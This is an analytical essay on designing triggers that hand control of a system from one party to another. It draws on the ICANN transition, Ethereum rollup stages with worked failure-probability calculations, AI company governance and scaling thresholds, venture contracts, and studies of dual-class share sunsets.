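# Choosing the triggers for handing over control of powerful technical systems

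## What is handed over, to whom, and what counts as a trigger

A handover trigger is an event or finding, fixed in advance, on which control of a system passes from one party to another. People who build powerful technical systems often promise such a handover. The makers usually run the system at first and promise to give up control on a certain date, once it has enough users, or once it can do certain things. The United States government made such a promise about the internet's central naming records in 2014 and kept it in 2016. Founders of blockchain protocols routinely make these promises. AI companies have written a few into their share structures and contracts, but they have more safety rules that look similar and don't transfer control.

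The holder is the party in control before the handover. The successor is whoever or whatever receives control, such as a company, a body of users, or sometimes a piece of software. Many triggers fire when a metric, meaning a quantity or a test result, reaches a set value, called the threshold. The certifier is the person or body that must then declare that this has happened, and is often the holder.

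### The parts of control

Control consists of five powers that different parties can hold: writing the rules, running the system from day to day, appointing the people who run it, stopping it in an emergency, and vetoing a particular change. A promise to "hand over control" without naming the power commits the holder to very little, because the holder can give up the least important of the five and truthfully claim to have kept its word.

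In the internet case, the government had only limited control to hand over. The domain name system is the set of databases that matches names people can remember to the numerical addresses computers use. One authoritative file at the top of the system, the root zone file, lists endings such as .com. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, written a month before the handover, describes who did what. ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, made the policy and carried out the central technical functions. Verisign, the company that operates .com, maintained the file. An agency of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had to approve changes, and it never refused one. In October 2016 NTIA let its contract with ICANN lapse, which ended both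 its veto and the government's hold over who performed the functions. ICANN continued to make policy. Members of Congress fought the plan, and they had a point, because even an unused veto may matter if ICANN goes bankrupt or an outside interest captures it.

A blockchain protocol is software that many computers run to keep a shared ledger. Its founders typically begin with the power to replace the code, and promise to pass that power to the users or give it up. Users who receive it usually decide by token vote, in which each unit of the protocol's tradable token counts as one vote. Rollups are networks that process transactions off the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. *The Stages Framework*, published by the rollup-rating site L2BEAT, places a rollup at stage 0 if a few entities control it, at stage 2 if code does, and at stage 1 if it falls in between.

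Different powers are handed over at different stages on that scale. At stage 1, a security council, a small group that can jointly override the software in an emergency, still has wide discretion. Bugs aside, only someone who has compromised at least 75% of its members can permanently block withdrawals or force through a false one. At stage 2, the council may act only on errors that show up on the chain itself. Someone may still be able to change the rules, but users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money before an unwelcome upgrade takes effect. A timelock is a compulsory delay between approving a change and applying it.

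AI companies divide the powers by class of share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects a majority of the directors but has no vote on general shareholder business. A company belonging to the seven founders casts 50.1% of the votes on that business. Buyers of the public shares can outvote neither group. The power to appoint a majority gives less control if its holder leaves a seat empty. Before the listing, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust could fill four, but one of those was vacant, so each side had three directors and the chief executive broke ties.

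### Duties that look like handovers

The best-known thresholds in AI come from scaling policies, in which a company publishes the safeguards it will require at given levels of model capability. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards or stop, but under most of these policies it does not hand control to anyone else.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

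OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the upper level, the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. This meant that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened protections, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold slowed the work and narrowed access to the most advanced cyber functions. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation, declared the threshold met and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it gave up none of its powers in the process.

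Anthropic's policy began in much the same way in 2023, with a promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. An amendment in April 2026 was a partial exception. It lets the trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and requires the trust to approve the choice of reviewers. This gives people outside management a real but modest veto, though Anthropic granted it by amending its own policy, not because a capability threshold had been reached.

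The two kinds of promise differ in whether the trigger, when it fires, lets anyone do something they could not do before, even if the old holder objects. Astra's threshold gives no one such a power.

At AI companies, the arrangements that hand control to somebody are mainly in share structures and contracts. The original agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a major shareholder, had a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as able as people across most kinds of work. According to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies settled on fixed terms instead. OpenAI (2026) announced a non-exclusive licence for Microsoft through 2032 and payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer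 and blogger Willison (2026) takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems the natural reading, although only two months earlier the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged.

### Five kinds of trigger

A date trigger takes effect on a set date. NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to expire on 30 September 2015, which made it a sunset, a power that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. NTIA extended the contract by a year and could have extended it to 2019.

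A size trigger fires when the system, or the organisation behind it, grows to a stated level in users, money or another countable measure. When Anthropic set up its trust, it planned to let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company met funding milestones. The company also said that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. This is a backstop date, by which the handover happens even if no other trigger has fired.

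Capability triggers depend on what the system can do. Anthropic's scaling policy has one for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company declared in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. This trigger, too, imposes duties without transferring control.

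When the trigger is a list of conditions, all of them must be met. NTIA required a plan that had broad community support, satisfied four principles (including the security and stability of the naming system) and did not replace NTIA with a government-led body. L2BEAT's lists include numerical requirements, such as five outside parties able to challenge a false result. These leave the certifier less to decide, but they omit anything that nobody managed to quantify.

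An event trigger takes effect when something happens to particular people or organisations, such as a founder's departure. The founders' 50.1% share at Anthropic ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Outsiders can check such an event fairly easily. The weakness is that the people whose power is at stake mostly decide for themselves whether to leave.

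Real handovers combine different kinds of trigger. The internet transfer had both a date and a list of conditions, and when the plan was still unfinished in 2015, the date was postponed and the conditions were kept.

### Gaming, timing and lock-in

Three questions apply to every trigger: whether anyone can game it, whether it fires too early or too late, and whether it makes existing faults hard to correct.

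Gaming means changing the metric, or its definition, without changing what it was meant to measure. The principle behind it is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the familiar wording from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

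Suppose the founders of a protocol promise to hand it over when 8,000 people use it. They cannot count people, so they count accounts. Every 100 people have so far opened about 125 accounts, so the founders set the threshold at 10,000 accounts. A year later, 4,000 people use the protocol through 5,000 accounts. An investor who wants the handover early opens another 5,000 accounts at 50 cents each. This costs $2,500 and triggers the handover at half the intended number of users. The number of accounts per person has risen from 1.25 to 2.5 because the promise gave the investor a reason to buy accounts.

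A founder who would rather stay can manipulate the same metric to delay the handover. Suppose the protocol actually has 8,000 users and 10,000 accounts. If the founder redefines "account" as "account active this week", the count may drop to 6,000, delaying the handover even though nobody has left. Definitions do change in practice, sometimes for good reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its research threshold referred to a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers, because the earlier text allowed both readings. Anthropic was defining a threshold that triggered its own duty, though it did not escape that duty, since it declared the threshold met seven months later.

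*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only the adversarial one involves somebody deliberately manipulating the metric. In the regressional case, the metric is an imperfect guide to the goal, so a basketball team that recruits on height alone will get tall players who are not the best available. In the causal case, people push up a metric that never produced the goal, as when a protocol pays strangers to open accounts and becomes no more useful. The extremal case is the most worrying for AI, because a relationship that held over the familiar range fails outside it, often with little warning. A threshold for a capability that no system has yet shown is outside that range by definition.

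In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between metric and goal are, that is, on the tail of the gap's distribution. Long tails favour the harmful form. The invented protocol roughly illustrates the difference. The 5,000 bought accounts are useless if they sit idle, but if each carries a vote in the body that is about to take over, the investor controls half of that body's votes.

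A handover can come too early or too late. If it comes too early, the system goes to a successor that is less safe or less able than the current holder. L2BEAT warns that its stages measure decentralisation, not security, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe rollup that qualifies for stage 2. A trigger can also be defined in a way that makes it late. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have gone through fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before this test is met. Presumably for that reason, OpenAI pairs it with an earlier indicator, a superhuman research agent. Anthropic relies on a forecast, which avoids the delay but risks acting on a wrong prediction. A false alarm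 wastes some time and money if the trigger only requires added safeguards, but it could do far more harm if the trigger transfers control permanently, so a threshold that suits a scaling policy may be a poor one for a handover.

Lock-in means that nobody can, with reasonable effort, correct a fault that existed at the handover. In software, a bug present at the handover stays unless somebody can still alter the code, and whoever can alter it has kept part of the control. L2BEAT compromises by permitting instant repairs only for bugs detected on the chain and requiring the 30-day exit for other unwanted upgrades. Anthropic instead lets sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change its trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as those powers grow. The company reasoned that by then it would have more experience and less need to revise. But a fault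 discovered only once the trust has its full powers will also be the hardest for shareholders to fix over the trustees' objection.

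## Working out how reliable the successor must be

A handover makes sense once the expected harm from the successor failing is less than the expected harm from the holder failing. Let pH and pS be the holder's and the successor's chances of failing over the same period, and let CH and CS be the severity of the consequences. Control should pass when pS × CS is less than pH × CH.

Suppose a company runs a payment network that has a 2% chance of failing each year. A failure would cost $10 million, because staff can stop the network and reverse most of the damage. The software due to replace them has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, but nobody could reverse its mistakes, so a failure would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year with the staff in control and $500,000 with the software. Although the software is four times as reliable, the company should keep control until the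 software's annual chance of failing drops below 0.2%.

A holder that cannot take control back should want the successor to be somewhat more reliable than this break-even point requires, because the estimates may be wrong and waiting usually improves them.

### Buterin's model of rollups

Vitalik Buterin (2025), one of Ethereum's founders, put numbers into this rule in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, where he asked when a rollup should move from one of L2BEAT's stages to the next. The successor is the rollup's proof system, the software that checks whether the results posted to Ethereum follow from the users' transactions. A bug in it could let an attacker steal everything the users have deposited. The holder is the security council, which can overrule the proof system, and the stages differ in how easily the council can do this.

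- At stage 0 a simple majority of the council is enough, so the proof system only gives advice. Buterin assumes a council of seven, in which four votes decide.
- At stage 1 it takes 75% of the council, or six votes out of eight. At least three members, enough to block a decision, must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
- At stage 2, if two proof systems give different answers, the council may only choose between them. Buterin's model has a single proof system, so at stage 2 the council has no role at all.

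He then assumes that each council member has a 10% chance of "breaking", independently of the others. A broken member both signs things that are false and fails to sign things that are true. Real failures are usually one or the other (a thief has the key, or the member has lost it), but combining them simplifies the calculation. The letter p stands for the chance that the proof system fails.

A stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of the seven council members break. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, each with a probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, for a total of about 0.255%. Adding the cases of five, six and seven broken members brings the total to 0.2728%. The quality of the proof system makes no difference, since the council can always overrule it.

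A stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. First, the proof system can fail, with probability p, when three or more of the eight members are broken, leaving too few sound members to provide the six signatures needed for a correction. The chance of three or more members being broken is 0.0381, so the chance of this failure is 0.0381p. Second, six or more broken members can force through a false result even if the proof system works, with a probability of 0.0000234. The total is 0.0381p + 0.0000234, which counts a negligible overlap twice. A stage 2 rollup fails whenever the proof system does, so its chance of failing is p.

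Setting these expressions equal gives the crossovers. Stage 1 matches stage 0 when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728, which gives p = 0.071, so stage 1 is safer than stage 0 when p is below about 7.1%. Stage 2 matches stage 1 when p = 0.0381p + 0.0000234, or 0.9619p = 0.0000234, which gives p = 0.0000243. Stage 2 is safer than stage 1 only if the proof system fails less than about 0.0024% of the time, or roughly once in 41,000.

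The gap between 7.1% and 0.0024% shows how much protection a working council provides. With p at 1%, a stage 1 rollup fails about 0.04% of the time, 25 times less often than a stage 2 rollup with the same software. Arbitrum One, the largest rollup, held $9.72 billion in July 2026, according to L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026). If a failure lost all of it, the expected loss would be about $97 million at stage 2 and $4 million at stage 1.

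Buterin treats every failure as equally bad. Differences in damage are easy to include, because the second crossover moves in proportion to the damage a rogue council does relative to a bug. If a rogue council did only a tenth as much damage as a bug, perhaps because its members are identifiable and can be sued, the proof system would have to be ten times more reliable, with p below 0.00024%.

### When the whole council fails together

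The second crossover is so low because six of eight people almost never fail independently. But council members can collude, and one attacker or government may be able to compromise all of them in the same way. Buterin mentions this weakness of the model but doesn't quantify it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the entire council fails at once, and that otherwise the members fail independently as before. A stage 1 rollup now fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0381p + 0.0000234). Setting this equal to p gives 0.9623p = 0.01002, so p = 0.0104. The second crossover rises from 0.0024% to about 1.04%, more than 400 times higher.

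| p (also the chance that stage 2 fails) | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 0 fails, with a 1% joint failure | Stage 1 fails, with a 1% joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.273% | 0.383% | 1.270% | 1.379% |
| 1% | 0.273% | 0.040% | 1.270% | 1.040% |
| 0.1% | 0.273% | 0.0062% | 1.270% | 1.006% |
| 0.01% | 0.273% | 0.0027% | 1.270% | 1.003% |
| 0.001% | 0.273% | 0.0024% | 1.270% | 1.002% |

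When p is small, joint failure accounts for nearly all of the risk at stage 1, so the threshold for a full handover to code is close to the chance that the holder fails as a group. Anyone writing such a promise would do better to estimate that chance than to count council seats.

The first crossover stays at 7.1%, because the same joint failure affects both councils. Buterin argues that correlation makes stage 1 more attractive as well as stage 2, which is right if the outside members make a joint failure less likely. With a 1% chance of joint failure for the stage 0 council and 0.5% for the stage 1 council, stage 1 is safer whenever p is below about 20%.

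Combining several proof systems can also lower p itself. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes running three and accepting a result when two agree. The first is optimistic, meaning that a result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. The second produces a zero-knowledge (ZK) proof, a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The third relies on secure hardware. If each failed independently 1% of the time, at least two would fail together about 0.03% of the time. That is well below the 1.04% limit but still more than ten times the 0.0024% limit. Independence is again doubtful, since programmers who misread the same specification can make the same mistake in all three.

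Buterin concludes that stage 0 is "pretty much never justified" and that rollups should launch at stage 1 or higher. The main objection he hears is that six of eight members may not sign quickly enough in an emergency. He proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others gather. He also warns against rushing to stage 2, especially if doing so takes engineers away from making the proof system safer.

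The model leaves out some of what councils do. L2BEAT reported that in April 2026 Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ETH, Ethereum's currency, linked to an attack on another project, KelpDAO. A council that can freeze stolen money is both useful and dangerous in ways that p doesn't capture.

### Why p is hard to know

Nobody has measured the inputs to this calculation. The 10% is an assumption, and Buterin does not say what period it covers, although a chance of failing means little without a time period. The result is very sensitive to the 10% figure. If each member independently breaks 5% of the time instead, the second crossover falls about sixtyfold, to 0.00004%.

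A clean record doesn't establish the value of p either. If a system has never failed, a standard rule of thumb is that the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of trials. If each year of running one rollup counts as a trial, showing that p is below 1.04% a year would take about 290 rollup-years without a failure, or some 36 years with eight rollups. Showing that p is below 0.0024% would take about 123,000 rollup-years. These figures are underestimates, because rollups that share code don't provide independent trials.

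Bugs can also go unnoticed in working software for a long time. On 3 November 2026, Scroll, a rollup that relies on ZK proofs, received a report of a flaw in its verifier, the program that checks the proofs. It had a repaired version in place a week later, and the company said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). The day before the report, Scroll's record would have looked as good as it did a month earlier.

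The tools for finding such flaws are improving quickly. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe how their AI auditor found a critical bug in an add-on library for OpenVM, a system for producing ZK proofs. The bug, which people confirmed before reporting it, let a dishonest prover forge one of the mathematical checks, but it was not in the core proving system. In November 2026 the head of the Aztec Foundation, which supports the Aztec rollup, said that AI-assisted reviews had found critical vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries of the rollup's fifth version. EconoTimes' *Aztec CEO Says Tierra Has Not Undergone Full Protocol Verification* (2026) adds that he could not rule out further bugs in its new release, only parts of which had undergone formal verification (a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires).

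Attackers can use the same tools, so p can rise even if the code doesn't change. As long as somebody can still repair the software, each bug that a friendly reviewer finds lowers p. After a handover to unchangeable code, bugs can't be fixed, so finding them mostly helps thieves.

### What L2BEAT's stages measure

L2BEAT's ratings assess who can override the code but don't measure how often it fails. Besides the 75% vote, stage 1 requires a council of at least eight publicly identified members, who may use pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as a single member. If anyone outside the council starts an upgrade, users must have at least seven days to leave.

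L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, from February 2026, comes a little closer to p. Projects must publish the source code of their proof software and instructions that let outsiders confirm that the code running on Ethereum matches it. L2BEAT also excludes the riskiest "trusted setups", which are one-off procedures that generate secret numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. L2BEAT reported that Facet V1, Zircuit and Loopring failed the setup requirement and that Lighter had not published enough source code. The new rules make it easier to look for bugs, but published code can still contain many of them.

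L2BEAT acknowledges that decentralisation is a guide to security only if a team gives up control when the danger from insiders exceeds the danger from bugs, which is Buterin's rule in words. It is researching a separate measure of bug risk, and the main difficulty is reviewing the audits of so many projects. Buterin wants sites like L2BEAT to show audits and the maturity of the proof system next to the stage. Until they do, a promise that "control passes at stage 2" relies on the team having checked p.

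Aztec's history in 2026 suggests that a network can reach the top rating while it has a known critical flaw. Its developers discovered a critical vulnerability in the live network on 17 March and planned to fix it in a new version in July, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*. In June, before the planned fix, the network reached stage 2, L2Beat's top rating, by giving up ownership of its rollup contract so that nobody can change the code, as The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reported.

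Also in June, an attacker took about $2 million from an older Aztec rollup that had been out of service for four years. This rollup was also unchangeable and at stage 2. The security firm BlockSec, cited in The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product*, found that the false withdrawals had passed the checks on the chain. Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* reported that the attack went through the "escape hatch", the function that lets users withdraw their money in an emergency. The current network runs on different code, so the theft is not evidence about its p, but it shows that a rollup can meet the stage 2 conditions and still lose its users' money.

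A different problem with Stage 1 is that projects have found easy ways to qualify. A project can satisfy the 75% rule for withdrawals by giving a small group of council members a job that the software ought to do. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, under discussion in December 2025, describes how the rollup Starknet let any three of its twelve council members take over if its usual operator stopped or censored users. In theory, the rollup gets stuck only if ten of the twelve refuse to help, but producing proofs takes a lot of equipment and coordination, and nobody had specified how a censored user would contact the council. Kinto, another rollup, made a minority of its council the only party allowed to challenge false results.

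L2BEAT saw more projects taking this route and less interest in strengthening proof systems, as one would expect from a rating that rewards only the first. These arrangements also undermine Buterin's calculation, which multiplies p by 0.0381 on the assumption that the proof system and the council fail independently. If council members also run or police the proof system, the same stolen keys may disable both.

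L2BEAT proposed that the stage 1 guarantee should hold even if the council disappeared. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on Starknet's forum, called this test a stage 2 requirement and asked L2BEAT to keep stage 1 stable and add a stage 3. Starknet had an interest in the outcome because it would have lost its rating under the proposal, but projects that build towards a published standard have a fair complaint when it changes. The February 2026 rules still made an exception for projects whose council minority produces the proofs, so the stricter test was evidently not in force by then.

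Few rollups have moved far up the scale. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* listed eight at stage 1 in August 2025: Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, Kinto, Optimism, Scroll, Starknet and Unichain. Kinto had lost the rating by December. Early in 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization* put two of more than 50 major rollups at stage 2. Aztec reached stage 2 in June, which would make three if the other two have kept that rating. *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl, 2026) still listed only "a handful" at stage 1 in May. In late 2026, then, there are probably about three rollups at stage 2, between five and ten at stage 1, and the rest at stage 0.

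Buterin wrote in February 2026, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, that progress to stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected". His own model suggests that this slowness may be sensible. Under it, a team that puts its proof system's chance of failure, p, at 2% should stay at stage 1. Optimism's fallback proved useful in August 2024, when it returned to permissioned proofs. The many teams still at stage 0 are harder to defend. Staying there is safer only if the proof system has more than a 7% chance of failing, and a team that thinks its own software is that unreliable should probably not be holding other people's money.

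### Contracts that depend on a signal

If the parties cannot observe p, they have to tie the handover to something they can observe. Economists have studied this problem in company financing. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) describes a founder who has an idea but no money and an investor who supplies the money. Later, someone will have to make a decision that the contract cannot describe in advance, such as whether to expand the company or sell it. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also values things like running the company. The right decision depends on how the business is doing. Both can see this, but in court they can prove only a signal, such as reported profit, that is only loosely connected with it.

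Aghion and Bolton show that control should go to the founder or the investor, whichever one's interests match the total value of the company. When neither party's interests match it in all circumstances, letting control depend on the signal can be best, provided the signal tracks the truth closely enough.

An invented example shows how reliable the signal that triggers a handover must be. Suppose a business is equally likely to do well or badly. If it does well, the founder's decision produces a total value of 100, while the investor would sell too soon and produce 60. If it does badly, the founder carries on and produces 20, while the investor closes the company and saves 50. Permanent control by the founder is therefore worth 60 on average, and permanent control by the investor is worth 55. A perfect signal, which gives control to the founder in good times and the investor in bad, is worth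 75. If the signal is right only a fraction q of the time, the arrangement is worth 40 + 35q. This beats permanent control by the founder when q is above 57%, so the signal must be better than a coin toss, but not by much.

The example ignores bargaining. In the full model, when the founder has control, the investor can pay them to change course, but when the investor has control, a founder without money can't do the same. This is one reason it matters who starts with control.

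L2BEAT's stages are a signal in this sense. A promise that depends on them can be worth making even though they don't measure p, as long as teams with good proof systems are more likely to reach the higher stages. The easy routes to stage 1 weaken that connection. The 57% also depends on the invented payoffs. If giving control to the wrong party did far more harm than the right choice did good, the signal would have to be right far more often.

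Real contracts look much as the theory predicts. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), read the contracts for 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. They recorded separately who was entitled to the profits, who had the votes, who filled the board and who got paid first if the company closed. The contracts often made these rights depend on measurable results, such as financial performance or regulatory approval of a product. When a company did badly, the investors tended to gain full control. As it improved, the founders kept or regained more control, and when it did very well, the investors gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits.

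Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of the cases and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and directors from outside both groups could decide a vote. Here too, most of the parties chose an arrangement between full control by the holder and full control by the successor, as in a stage 1 rollup. The comparison is limited because a venture-backed company can renegotiate its triggers when it raises more money, as it usually does, while a rollup that has given up the power to change its code cannot. The 14 firms also chose to share their contracts, so the sample isn't random, and the contracts don't show whether the companies did better because of the terms.

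## Setting a date

Parties who cannot find a reliable signal can set a date instead. A date is easy to check, and a holder who regrets the promise cannot plausibly deny that the day has come. Nobody can bring it forward by opening extra accounts. But the date may arrive before the successor is ready. The US government first planned to finish its handover to ICANN by 2000, but the handover took until 2016.

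An invented example shows how much this weakness can cost. A company will hand its network to an organisation of users on a fixed date. The organisation has a 10% chance of being ready by the end of year one, 30% by year two, 55% by year three, 75% by year four, 88% by year five and 95% by year six. Handing over to an unready organisation costs $10 million, and each year that a ready one has to wait costs $1 million. The end of year five has the lowest average cost, at $2.9 million. This consists of $1.2 million for the 12% chance of a premature handover and $1.7 million for an average wait of 1.7 years. The average cost would be $3.45 million for year four and $3.08 million for year six.

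A perfect test of readiness would save the whole $2.9 million, so the company should rely on a date alone only if it has no decent test, or if testing costs more than it saves. The best date also depends on how much damage a premature handover would do. If it cost $50 million, year six would beat year five by $2.6 million, and users who were ready early would have to wait longer.

### Default dates and decision dates

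A promised handover date can be either a default date or a decision date. On a default date, the holder's power ends unless somebody extends it. On a decision date, somebody has to decide on the handover, and the holder stays in control until they do.

Suppose a council of 100 members needs 51 votes to pass any motion. On the chosen day, 45 members want the handover, 30 oppose it and 25 don't turn up. If the rules call for a vote to hand over control, the motion gets 45 votes and fails, so the holder stays. If the rules call for a vote to extend the holder's power, that motion gets 30 votes and fails, so control passes.

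A decision date favours a holder that wants to stay, because missed meetings, further studies and close votes all leave it in charge. A default date gives the same advantage to the successor, which can block an extension by doing nothing. The successor may also have less reason to prepare, since it will receive control anyway.

How firm a date is also depends on who can extend it. NTIA's contract with ICANN expired by default, but NTIA could renew it, so in practice NTIA decided when to give up control. The fixed years that replaced the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft are firmer because neither company can change them alone.

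### Founders with extra votes

The best evidence on dates comes from dual-class companies, where the founders' shares typically carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed on US exchanges in 2025, compared with 25 out of 380 in 2000. Some dual-class companies' charters contain a sunset, which turns the founders' shares into ordinary ones on a set date or after a specified event. Here the founders are the holder and the public shareholders are the successor.

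In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that the benefits of founder control shrink as a company ages, while its costs grow. One reason is that founders can sell most of their shares and still keep control. A founder who owns 30% of the shares, with ten votes each where other shares have one, holds 81% of the votes. After selling down to 10%, the founder still holds 53% of the votes but bears only ten cents of every dollar the company wastes, and so has little reason to give up control even when it is doing harm. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that the extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the shareholders who would gain control, those with no ties to the founder, approve an extension.

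Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took up the argument in a speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), posted by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. He accepted that extra votes can help for a limited time by protecting entrepreneurs from short-term pressure, according to IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018). His staff compared 71 dual-class companies that had a sunset with 86 that did not, all of them listed between 2001 and 2016. The two groups' valuations began to diverge two years after listing. By year seven, companies without a sunset traded at what Jackson called "a significant discount" to the others.

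This comparison is weaker than it sounds. In *SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson and Perpetual Dual Class Shares*, Sharfman (2018) objected first to the measure of company value. Tobin's q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Jackson's staff used a simplified version based on accounting values, which miss much of what a software company builds for itself. Jackson said another method had given similar results, but he had not published them when Sharfman wrote. The staff had also counted Google among the companies with a sunset, although its sunset takes effect only when the founders die. It is hard to see why such a distant event would affect valuations within two years.

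The companies in the sample were also young. By Ritter's broader count, 216 dual-class companies listed from 2001 to 2016, but only 107 of them listed early enough to reach their seventh anniversary by the end of 2017. The seven-year result must therefore rest on a fraction of the 157 companies, divided between two groups. Companies also choose whether to have a sunset, so founders who accept one may differ in other ways from founders who refuse.

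Later studies give better evidence that the value of founder control declines. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, describe work by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones that listed at about the same time. At the end of the listing year, the average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted until year six and became a discount of about 0.2 from year seven. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium, and the later discount appeared mainly where the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake had widened.

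*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) examines companies that switched between single-class and dual-class shares. Between 1971 and 2022, about 230 companies adopted dual-class shares after listing and about 350 abolished them. Adopting them raised q by 0.21 in the first year, compared with companies that kept a single class, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten years. Investors seem to have expected this. When companies no more than 12 years old announced that they would adopt dual-class shares, their shares beat the market by 2.9% on average. The figure for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower. Share-price reactions don't depend on q, so Sharfman's first objection doesn't apply to them.

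Kim and colleagues nevertheless doubt that sunsets are a good idea. They argue that founders work harder on things that are valuable only to their own company, such as its particular technology, if they know that nobody can remove them afterwards, and that a sunset weakens this incentive from the start. When companies without a sunset abolished their extra votes, their valuations fell at first, but there was no visible change at companies with a sunset. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the founders with sunsets had been working less hard all along. A simpler explanation is that investors had read the charter and the price already reflected the change.

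Ritter's figures on returns seem to favour founder control more strongly. He followed companies that listed from 1980 to 2024 for up to three years, starting from their first closing price. The 309 dual-class technology companies returned 42.7% on average, 18.6 percentage points more than established companies of similar size and valuation. The 3,025 single-class technology companies returned 19.7%, 2.4 points less than their matches. The difference nearly disappears outside technology, where dual-class companies trailed their matches by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

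We can learn little about sunsets from these returns, because Ritter doesn't separate companies that have one from those that don't, and three years is too short to reach the period in which the other studies found a discount. A founder with an unusually promising company can also more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may reflect the company's success rather than cause it. A review of US studies, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), found that dual-class companies had lower valuations on average but gave investors returns at least as good as those of similar companies. Buyers who pay less at the start because they distrust the structure can earn a normal return even if the structure does harm.

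The studies suggest that the advantage of founder control lasts roughly six to ten years on average. Adams and Ferreira still regard the evidence on value as inconclusive, partly because the companies that choose extra votes have changed so much, from mostly family and media firms in the older samples to mostly founder-led technology firms in the recent ones.

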